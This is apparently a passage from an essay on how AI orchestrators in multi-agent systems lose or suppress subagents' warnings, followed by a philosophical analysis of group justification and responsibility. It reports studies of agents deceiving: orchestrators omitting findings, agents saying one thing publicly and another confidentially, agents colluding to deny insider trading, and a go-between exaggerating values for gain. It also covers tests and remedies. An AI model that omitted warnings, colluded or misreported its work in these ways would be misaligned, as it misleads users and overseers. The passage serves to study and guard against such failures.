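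Findings are especially likely to be lost when agents summarise earlier summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports tests of six models that had to pass on rules they had worked out for themselves. Every model lost something in the handover, but most of the loss came from this repeated summarising, and it disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the full record. If each summary has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the warning about the heater's vent, the warning has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five successive summaries, but a 90 per cent chance if the fifth summary comes straight from the original report.

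Doubts may be even easier to lose than facts. Suppose two laboratory files disagree about how hot the heater gets, and a subagent picks the more recent figure. The orchestrator's notes may then give that temperature without mentioning the disagreement. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this process, in which one agent makes an uncertain choice and a later agent treats the result as settled. The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

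### Overruling the agent that is right

An orchestrator can also read the right report and reject it. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a representative agent answered questions after reading the answers and reasons of five other agents. The questions had known answers and included academic problems and choices between software tools. The researchers instructed some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most of the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, coped with one or two wrong peers, but their accuracy collapsed when three of the five were wrong. With all five wrong, Gemma3 12B answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions correctly in some tests. Accuracy also fell further when the arguments for the wrong answer were longer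 or came from more capable models.

Siding with a majority can be reasonable. If five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. But subagents that are copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent agents. The experiment shows that a representative agent can give way to a wrong majority, but not how often honest subagents would form one, because the researchers had told the wrong peers what to argue.

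Agents also seem to be bad at deferring to an expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, formed teams of four different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in some cases. The teams discussed each question for four rounds and then took a majority vote. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, they fell between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent short of their best member. (If the best member alone gets 80 questions right and the team gets 60, the shortfall is 25 per cent.)

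Pappu and colleagues found that telling the teams which member was the expert helped only a little, so not knowing whom to trust seems to have been only a small part of the problem. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams diluted the expert's view more. Human teams usually match their best member once they know who it is. Compromising also protected the agent teams, since a single member instructed to sabotage the team did little harm.

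These teams had no orchestrator, so the result applies to orchestrated systems only if an orchestrator makes similar compromises. Such a compromise could do real harm in the heater example. If one subagent says that the heater is a fire hazard and three say that it is fine, none of the evidence supports "safe with minor reservations." *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case where a correct minority view was abandoned after the other agents criticized it, and another where agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates.

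### Results that grow in the write-up

The last step can make a weak result look strong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also describes agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability, where the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

Sometimes the exaggeration is already in the subagent's report. Suppose the heater company asks for a safer vent, and a subagent designs one that would prevent only a few of the fires but reports that it has solved the problem. An orchestrator that copied this report word for word into its answer would mislead the company.

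Developers measure this kind of honesty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. An earlier card, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) by the consultancy Digital Applied. If those figures are right, reports from newer subagents should be much more reliable, though a model that is honest about its own work could still drop a caveat from somebody else's.

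### Telling an accident from suppression

All these losses could be accidents, but an orchestrator might also leave out the fires because of what the company would conclude from them, which would be suppression. Better notes would help an orchestrator that forgets findings, but one that hides them could still leave them out.

It is hard to establish what a language model intends, and some researchers avoid the question. In *Trilemma* (2026), where agents negotiate over which of two employees gets an assignment both want, an agent counts as attempting deception if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false. This definition doesn't mention intentions, and it also covers misdirection, in which an agent says only true things but substitutes another reason for the real one. An orchestrator that always reported the passed tests and never the fires could meet this definition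 even if every sentence it wrote was true.

A pattern of omissions can provide evidence that a single omission can't. Suppose two orchestrators each receive 100 findings in favour of selling various products and 100 against, and each omits 40 of them from its answers.

| | Favourable findings left out | Unfavourable findings left out |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator A | 20 | 20 |
| Orchestrator B | 5 | 35 |

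Orchestrator A seems to omit findings at random. Orchestrator B omits them selectively, since chance would almost never produce such a lopsided split. But B's omissions could still have a cause other than bias against warnings. For example, subagents may put their warnings at the end of long reports, and B may cut whatever comes last. To check, one could move the favourable findings to the end and see whether B starts omitting those instead.

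One could also give B the same reports but change what it knows about the reader. If B mentions the fires to a safety inspector but omits them for a user eager to start selling, forgetfulness isn't the explanation. Finally, one could ask B directly whether any subagent reported a problem. A careless orchestrator that still has the reports should look and say yes. If B checks the reports and still says no, it is very hard to call the omission an accident.

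Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, ran an experiment much like the test with different readers. Two agents discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a scientific paper early, without instructions to agree or persuade. In each turn, an agent gave one answer that its partner would see and another that the researchers described as confidential. In some runs, one agent had a reason to please its partner, such as a past favour or a future grant. The experiment covered ten models and 750 runs.

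That agent's public and off-the-record positions differed about 40 per cent of the time when it had such a reason, and about 3 per cent when it did not.

| Model | No added reason to please | Past reason to please | Future reason to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

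In some of the confidential answers, the agents said they had gone along with their partner because of career risk or an obligation to a sponsor. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues rightly don't treat these answers as the agents' true beliefs, since a model may just be producing what a junior researcher would plausibly say in private. But the results show that what an agent reports can depend on who will read it. Subagents don't usually have careers or sponsors, so the effect may be much smaller in ordinary orchestrated systems. The large differences between models suggest that each one would need to be tested for it.

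Private reasoning sometimes gives more direct evidence of suppression. *When Agents Collude* (2026) includes a simulated investment firm in which three agents running on Gemma-3-27B trade on inside information about a merger. When their manager asks whether they knew of it in advance, they privately agree to deny it and leave out the source, and then each sends a matching false account. One agent had written in its private reasoning that "honesty is not a priority". The paper presents this as an example from before the researchers trained the model against deception, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

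Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case where the model omitted something from an answer and appeared to recognise that the omission was deceptive. The absence of such reasoning proves much less than its presence, since a model may leave something out without writing down why.

### Tests of the orchestrator itself

Few published tests compare what subagents reported with what their orchestrator told the user. The automated audit in the Mythos 5.1 system card doesn't include scenarios with several agents, so its finding about false claims of completion is little evidence of how the model passes on other agents' work.

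In one experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a go-between agent receives the true values of several targets and reports a value for each to a second agent, which chooses first. The design is suitable because the researchers know exactly what the go-between knew and can compare its report with the truth. In one case, the go-between exaggerated the value of poor targets, the other agent chose them, and the go-between took the good ones in the next round, so the exaggeration was plainly not a mistake. But the go-between was competing with the agent it reported to, and an orchestrator doesn't normally compete with its user. A similar test without the competition would be more informative.

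*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tests whether it matters if the other agents know that an orchestrator exists, not whether findings are suppressed. Fukui ran 365 simulations with groups of five agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had an open leader, some had a hidden orchestrator that edited the agents' messages and sent them to the group as automatic updates, and some had no leader.

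In one half of the study, the agents discussed how to respond to increasingly coercive demands. In groups with long ethical instructions, hidden orchestrators devoted 44 per cent of their actions to private monologue, compared with 22 per cent for open leaders and 11 per cent for the agents working under a hidden orchestrator. Groups with a hidden orchestrator also scored higher on what Fukui calls dissociation, an index based on monologue and counts of certain words. Such an index probably reveals little about a model's internal state. Fukui also registered the study's plan after collecting some of the data, though before analysing them.

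In the other half, the groups reviewed a software specification containing three planted errors. All 125 groups caught at least one, whatever their structure. The scoring was generous, since it relied on keywords and registered at least one hit in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors. But words connected with the planted contradiction and security flaw were several times more common when the specification contained those errors, so the groups probably did notice them. Fukui had also planned to measure how often feedback from other agents was suppressed under a hidden orchestrator, but could not test this because the groups did uniformly well.

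### Remedies

Some developers have subagents store their full work so that the orchestrator's summary isn't the only copy. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic recommends that subagents save their outputs outside the conversation and send the orchestrator a short reference to them. This should reduce the information lost in retelling, and it lets an auditor compare the final answer with the subagents' original outputs.

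The evidence for this practice is indirect. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* supports writing from the full record. Sun and colleagues added the full description of the missing requirement to 64 handoff notes, most of them damaged, and ran each note twice. The final agent recognised the requirement 99.2 per cent of the time, up from 6.2 per cent, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero.

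In a separate comparison, adding only a label with an instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite reduced them to 73.4 per cent. So if an orchestrator must shorten a report, the instruction that follows from a warning seems the most important part to keep. In the heater example, the orchestrator would write "do not sell until someone has fixed the vent" and not only "two heaters caught fire".

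Sun and colleagues also tried leaving the damaged notes unchanged and telling the final agent to check whether it had authorisation, which cut forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent. This is a good safeguard, but the notes were still wrong, and another agent could later rely on them for something else. Stored outputs are also limited, because they help only if someone opens them, and an orchestrator uses summaries partly to avoid reading everything.

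Srinivasan and colleagues tested changes to how the team was organised. On the sepsis task, they compared each version of the team with single agents, some of which were given an extra reminder about safety, to check whether a change did more than remind the agents about safety.

| Change to the team | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| The manager writes a safety specification and names one coder as safety lead | Reliably restored single-agent levels of safety |
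| Safety lead only | Worked well for three models, unevenly for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 |
| Safety specification only | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| Group chat | Partial improvement for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| Review of each coder's work, even with a focus on safety | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder responsible for safety, or all concerns go to the manager | No reliable improvement |

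The coders had a specification of what the whole program had to achieve, and the safety lead had the authority to change any file to achieve it. Making every coder responsible gave them all that authority, but apparently each could still leave the problem to the others.

These experiments measured how safe the finished program was, not whether the manager passed on what the coders had found. For written answers, the nearest equivalent of a safety lead might be a subagent that compares the orchestrator's draft with the original reports and can correct important omissions. Asking every subagent to watch for omissions would probably help less.

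## Whether the AI system is justified in what it reports

Suppose Maria, a buyer for a chain of pharmacies, asks an AI system whether a herbal sleeping pill is safe to sell. The system's orchestrator starts four subagents, which review clinical trials, doctors' case reports, animal studies and customers' complaints. Each finds good evidence that the pill damages the liver, and no subagent's findings undermine another's. Each also finds something reassuring, for example that most people who take the pill notice no side effects. The orchestrator then tells Maria that the review found no significant concern.

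This could have happened in at least three ways.

- **Unread.** The orchestrator never opens the reports. It relies on a vague impression that herbal remedies are mild.
- **Lost.** The orchestrator has software cut each report to two sentences before reading it. The cuts remove everything about the liver, and the orchestrator sincerely concludes that the pill is safe.
- **Omitted.** The orchestrator reads all four reports in full and accepts that the pill damages the liver, but it mentions only the reassuring facts.

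Lackey, Silva and the others devised their accounts of group justification for juries, committees and companies. Recent philosophical work on AI teams has mostly been about whether the teams are agents, not whether their beliefs are justified. The verdicts below are therefore extrapolations, and the philosophers concerned might reject some of them. The verdicts also assume, for now, that AI agents can have beliefs and that these five agents form a group.

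### Who settles the system's view

If all five agents are operative members, the system's answer is hard to justify. On a simple summative account, the system justifiedly believes that the pill is harmful, because at least four of its five members do. Lackey's account gives the same result, since the subagents' bases are compatible and full disclosure would only strengthen the case for harm. On Silva's account, the subagents' evidence counts against any belief that the pill is safe.

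On a joint acceptance account, the system may have no view, because the subagents submitted their reports without accepting anything on the system's behalf. A defender could reply that the subagents left the decision to the orchestrator. Schwengerer, following Gilbert, allows that executives can jointly authorise a finance officer to settle financial questions for all of them. But the subagents did not authorise anyone, since whoever built the system gave the orchestrator the authority to decide.

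Counting the orchestrator as the only operative member is at least as natural, since it alone decides the answer. The table gives the verdicts on whether the system is justified in believing that the pill raises no significant concern.

| Account | All five agents are operative | Only the orchestrator: Unread | Only the orchestrator: Lost | Only the orchestrator: Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | No | No | Yes | No |
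| Joint acceptance, no ceiling | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint acceptance, with ceiling | No | No | Only if it could not easily have checked | No |
| Lackey's | No | No | Only if the subagents are not members | No |
| Silva's | No | No | Only if it had no duty to check | No |
| Brown's | Same as for the orchestrator alone | No | Only if the summaries rarely lose warnings | No |

The answer in Unread is not justified on any account. The orchestrator neglects its duty as plainly as Silva's teacher would if she graded essays without reading them. Silva adds that it makes no difference what the neglected evidence would have shown. So even if all four subagents had found the pill harmless, an orchestrator that never looked at their findings would have been lucky rather than justified.

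In Omitted, leaving the subagents out of the count doesn't make the answer justified, because the orchestrator has read their reports and has the same grounds for believing in the harm. Only joint acceptance without the ceiling makes it justified. The orchestrator has accepted the reassuring facts as the system's reasons and refused the rest, as the directors do in Ignoring Evidence. With the ceiling, the answer is not justified, because the findings are plainly relevant to a safety review and the orchestrator already has them.

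The accounts yield different results in Lost. The orchestrator has four clean summaries and perhaps no reason to distrust them, so on a simple summative account its belief is justified and so is the system's. With the ceiling, or on Silva's account, justification depends largely on whether the orchestrator should have opened the originals. If it could have opened them in one step and the question was whether a pill is poisonous, it probably should have. If the software had deleted them, the orchestrator may have done all it could.

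Lackey's account is worded so that the operative members must be justified, but the members in general must disclose their evidence. Subagents with no say in the answer can therefore defeat the system's justification if they are members. If they are only tools, they have nothing to disclose in the relevant sense, and the system may be justified.

Brown's account depends least on who is operative, because it treats members as witnesses who testify to the group. In Lost, the witnesses gave good testimony, but the system registered it incorrectly. The system could still be a reliable recipient of testimony if it made this mistake with one warning in a thousand, but not if it did so with half of them.

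In a slightly different version of Lost, which is harder to judge, the orchestrator reads the full reports but then works from its own notes, which leave out the evidence about the liver. Silva allows a group to keep basing a belief on evidence that its members have forgotten. It is less clear whether forgotten evidence against a belief still counts. If it doesn't, an orchestrator could become justified in calling the pill safe just by omitting the liver evidence from its notes.

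Schwengerer's weights allow a position between counting everyone and counting only the orchestrator. If the subagent that read the trials has most of the say about them, its findings are easily available to the system, even though no other agent has seen them. Schwengerer also denies that a group can make evidence less available by limiting discussion among its members, so the system would not be excused because its subagents couldn't message one another. This position seems to be the best fit for systems that divide work by subject, because it takes account of the orchestrator's control over the answer and still counts the subagents' findings as the system's evidence.

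The version closest to the tobacco company is Omitted. Every agent in it justifiedly believes that the pill is harmful, but the system's official position is that the pill raises no significant concern. If the system believes its official position, then Omitted, like Lackey's Philip Morris cases, is an exception to the original principle about operative members but not to the amended one. If the orchestrator is an operative member, Unread and Lost are not exceptions even to the original principle, because the orchestrator does not believe that the pill is harmful.

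### A group, or one agent using tools

Many developers would not describe the system as a group. In the design in *AOrchestra* (2026), an orchestrator can act directly, finish the task, or delegate part of it to a subagent as a tool call, much as it might call a calculator. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes tools that contain their own agent, which sifts through material and returns only essential information. With that design, Lost can happen without a malfunction if a subagent misjudges what is essential. *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) adds that many supposedly multi-agent systems are closer to a single agent that calls tools or other models in sequence, with no real cooperation or negotiation.

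If the system is a single agent, we can judge its justification as we would an individual's. A doctor who orders four blood tests might never open the results, read a printout with a page missing, or read all the results and ignore them. We would call her belief that the patient is healthy unjustified in the first and last cases. In the second, we might excuse it if she had no sign that a page was missing. These verdicts are close to those for a group with one operative member, so whether we treat the system as a group or a single agent matters mainly in Lost.

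Labeling something a tool doesn't settle the choice, because in software "tool" only describes how one program calls another. An accountant would still belong to her firm if the staff had to send her every question through an online form.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, instead use behaviour to decide when several agents count as one collective agent. They do when we can predict their joint actions by treating those actions as rational and goal-directed. The paper's example is a common design in machine learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims at the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does. Because anything can pass for a rational agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, the paper also defines a non-trivial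 agent, whose actions must vary across at least some circumstances.

One could test Maria's system this way by changing what the subagents find and seeing whether the answer changes. In Unread it never would, so the subagents contribute nothing and there is hardly a group at all. In Lost it would change whenever a changed finding survived the cuts. In Omitted it might change only for good news, which would make the five agents look like one agent whose goal is to get the pill on sale. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a related statistical test of whether a set of language models is an integrated collective or just a collection. Both tests concern how agents act together, so a group could pass them and still believe things on terrible grounds.

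Other conditions are harder for an AI team to meet. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2025), a group agent needs members who acquiesce in the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, and it must be able to make and honour commitments. The orchestrator is a spokesperson of a sort, but a team that exists for twenty minutes can't promise to tell Maria if new evidence turns up. A permanent review service that kept records and issued corrections would come closer. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) sets criteria for combinations of people and machines: aligned goals, complementary functions and stable interaction, but not shared consciousness. The functions in Maria's system are clearly complementary, but an orchestrator that hides what its subagents found may not share their goals.

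The comparison with a company is therefore useful but limited. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats teams of AI agents as functionally like organisations, because they also have to divide and coordinate work, but it doesn't claim that they are organisations in the legal or moral sense. An employee who finds that a product is dangerous can phone a director, complain to a regulator or raise it again next year. A subagent that has handed in its report usually can't do any of this, so there are fewer ways for its finding to reach others. On the other hand, a developer can keep a complete record of what each agent read and wrote, while establishing something similar in the tobacco litigation took months of testimony.

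An online post, *Scattered thoughts on what it means for an LLM to believe*, makes the comparison with a different kind of company, where everyone privately expects a project to fail but nobody says so, and the company carries on as if it would succeed. That company needs staff who are more willing to speak up, but Maria's subagents did speak up, so her system needs to take better account of what they report.

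### Counting copies

The four subagents may all be copies of the orchestrator. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) opens with a story in which an assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet, with help from other companies' agents. Months later the FBI calls, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the change. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen. They suggest looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires that work together to cause action, but admit that these are very hard to find in a swarm.

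There is some evidence that copies of one model can reach different beliefs from the same facts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Copies that read different facts should differ more. Chalmers reaches a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, not to the model. Since each subagent has its own thread, there would be four such entities.

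But if every copy counts as a full member, the system can add members very easily, whereas a company would have to hire more directors. Suppose the orchestrator starts ten more copies and shows each one only the reassuring facts. Each of the ten is justified in thinking that the pill is safe, and they outnumber the four subagents that know about the liver. On a simple summative account, the system could now justifiedly believe that the pill is safe, although nobody has learned anything new.

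Lackey's requirement of full disclosure blocks this trick, because the four original reports would still be disclosed. Schwengerer's weights could also block it if copies that read the same material together received only one member's weight. A summativist could adopt a similar rule, but they would then be counting bodies of evidence more than believers.

### Whether these agents can believe or lie

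All of this assumes that the agents have beliefs. To test whether the assumption is useful, Smolin and Wilder gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about what to do. They checked whether a single number, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and some changed their decisions when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet.

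This shows that the concept of belief helps predict what these models do. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, address this question by examining models' internal representations and dispositions to act. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we may provisionally credit models with undemanding states such as belief and knowledge, but should be more careful about consciousness.

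Lying requires more than belief, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says it is highly controversial whether even the best models have intentions or can assert anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that LLMs lack the intentions needed to mean anything by their words. If that is right, the orchestrator in Omitted didn't tell Maria anything, so it didn't lie to her.

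Asking an orchestrator directly about its findings can help to distinguish Lost from Omitted without settling this. Smolin and Wilder found that for the best models, the answer to one direct question about probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. We could therefore ask the orchestrator how likely it is that the pill damages the liver. An answer of 5 per cent would suggest that it never received the findings, and 90 per cent that it received them and left them out. The check is imperfect, since an orchestrator that hid the findings once might hide them again, and the experiment didn't give models a reason to conceal anything.

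Chalmers offers the term "quasi-beliefs" for readers who doubt that models have real beliefs. If we use that term, the verdicts in the table are about quasi-beliefs, but it still matters whether the evidence inside the system supported its answer.

### What Maria may believe

Maria's justification is separate from the system's. Like the creationist teacher's pupils, she could be justified in believing something that her source does not believe. Even *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* accepts that people can gain true beliefs and knowledge from those outputs. Conversely, the system might have excellent grounds for an answer that Maria accepts only because the report has a professional layout.

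She reads the same words in Unread, Lost and Omitted. If she has good reason to trust the system and sees no sign of a problem, she seems equally justified in all three, just as a careful reader can be justified in believing a good forgery. A reliabilist such as Goldman could disagree, because an orchestrator that never opens its subagents' reports is much less reliable than one that occasionally gets a bad summary.

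Once she learns that orchestrators sometimes drop findings, what she should think depends on how often they do. Suppose one in ten of the products she asks about is harmful, and the subagents always find the harm and never raise a false alarm. The table shows how likely a product is to be harmful when the orchestrator reports no significant concern.

| Share of warnings that the orchestrator drops | Chance that the product is harmful |
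|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

An orchestrator that drops 30 per cent of warnings still gives her useful information, since it cuts the risk by about two-thirds, but one that drops them all, as in Unread, gives her none.

Whether the information is good enough depends on what she does with it. Suppose selling a safe pill gains the chain £10,000 and selling a harmful one does damage worth £490,000. The formula for acting on a claim then requires her to be at least 98 per cent sure that the pill is safe before selling it. She could rely on an orchestrator that drops 5 per cent of warnings, but not on one that drops 30 per cent. Someone who was just curious about the pill could reasonably believe either orchestrator.

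Maria also has a duty to check, which a curious reader doesn't have. If the system has saved the subagents' reports and she can open them, they are like the unread letter under the doormat. Reading any one of the four would be enough here, because every subagent found the harm. If only one had found it, a report picked at random would reveal it a quarter of the time, so she should read all four.

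*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) identifies verification and proper attribution as serious problems when information passes through several AI intermediaries. Attribution would help Maria less than she might expect. If the orchestrator linked each sentence of its answer to a subagent's report, she could confirm that most users notice no side effects, but she would find what the orchestrator left out only if she read past the cited sentence.

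Few people can check everything they rely on. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that individuals get part of their justification from collective standards and owe certain duties in return. If pharmacists had tested such AI systems together and published how often the systems drop warnings, Maria could reasonably rely on the results without repeating the tests. But if every pharmacy chain used the system only because the others did, their combined confidence would provide very little justification for trusting it.

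### Who answers for the report

If the chain sells the pill and a customer's liver fails, someone should answer for the report, but the AI system is a poor candidate. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* explains that we usually blame only those who have some grasp of moral matters, which is why a dog that dirties the carpet is not guilty. Many philosophers think the same is true of current AI systems. List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability to someone else.

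That leaves the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built the review service, and the user. Their shares of the blame plausibly depend on what went wrong. In Lost, the deployer chose software that cut every report to two sentences. In Unread, the deployer could easily have checked whether the orchestrator opened the files. In Omitted, the developer may be more to blame, especially if its own tests had shown that the model tends to hide bad news. But the deployer would have invited the omission if it had told the orchestrator to keep its answers encouraging, and so would Maria if she had asked only for reasons to stock the pill.

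A developer can't foresee everything its model will do in a group by testing the model alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that interaction among language models can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects depend on the size of the group in unexpected ways. This is a reason to expect the deployer, who decides how many agents there are and how they communicate, to test the whole team.

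The pharmacy chain can't pass all the responsibility back to them. Schwengerer argues that a company that sells a product in effect guarantees its safety, so we can expect the company to have evidence for that guarantee. The chain is also a group, and it now believes that the pill is safe. If Maria could have opened the subagents' reports, the chain should have had the evidence in them, and the ceiling applies to its belief as well as to the system's.

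Courts that treated AI agents like employees could have trouble classifying the misreport. In Lost, no single agent both knew about the harm and wrote the answer, so a court looking for an agent with a fraudulent intention would find none. If the court instead added up what all the agents knew, the system would seem to have deceived Maria, when it had only garbled a message. The misreport is better described as negligence by the people who built or used the system.

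Even then, someone has to establish which people were in charge. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which AI agents would run but identifiable people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would need a digital certificate tracing it to the owners. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The AI agents in charge would also have a reason to prevent harm, because paying damages would use up money and computing power they needed for their own goals.

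If such an entity had produced Maria's report, she would at least know whom to sue. The threat of losing money might also deter an orchestrator from hiding the findings, as the one in Omitted did, if it cared what happened to the entity after its task ended. The threat would make no difference in Lost, where the orchestrator sincerely believed its answer, unless the owners or the managing agents had already responded to it by checking what their summaries were leaving out.
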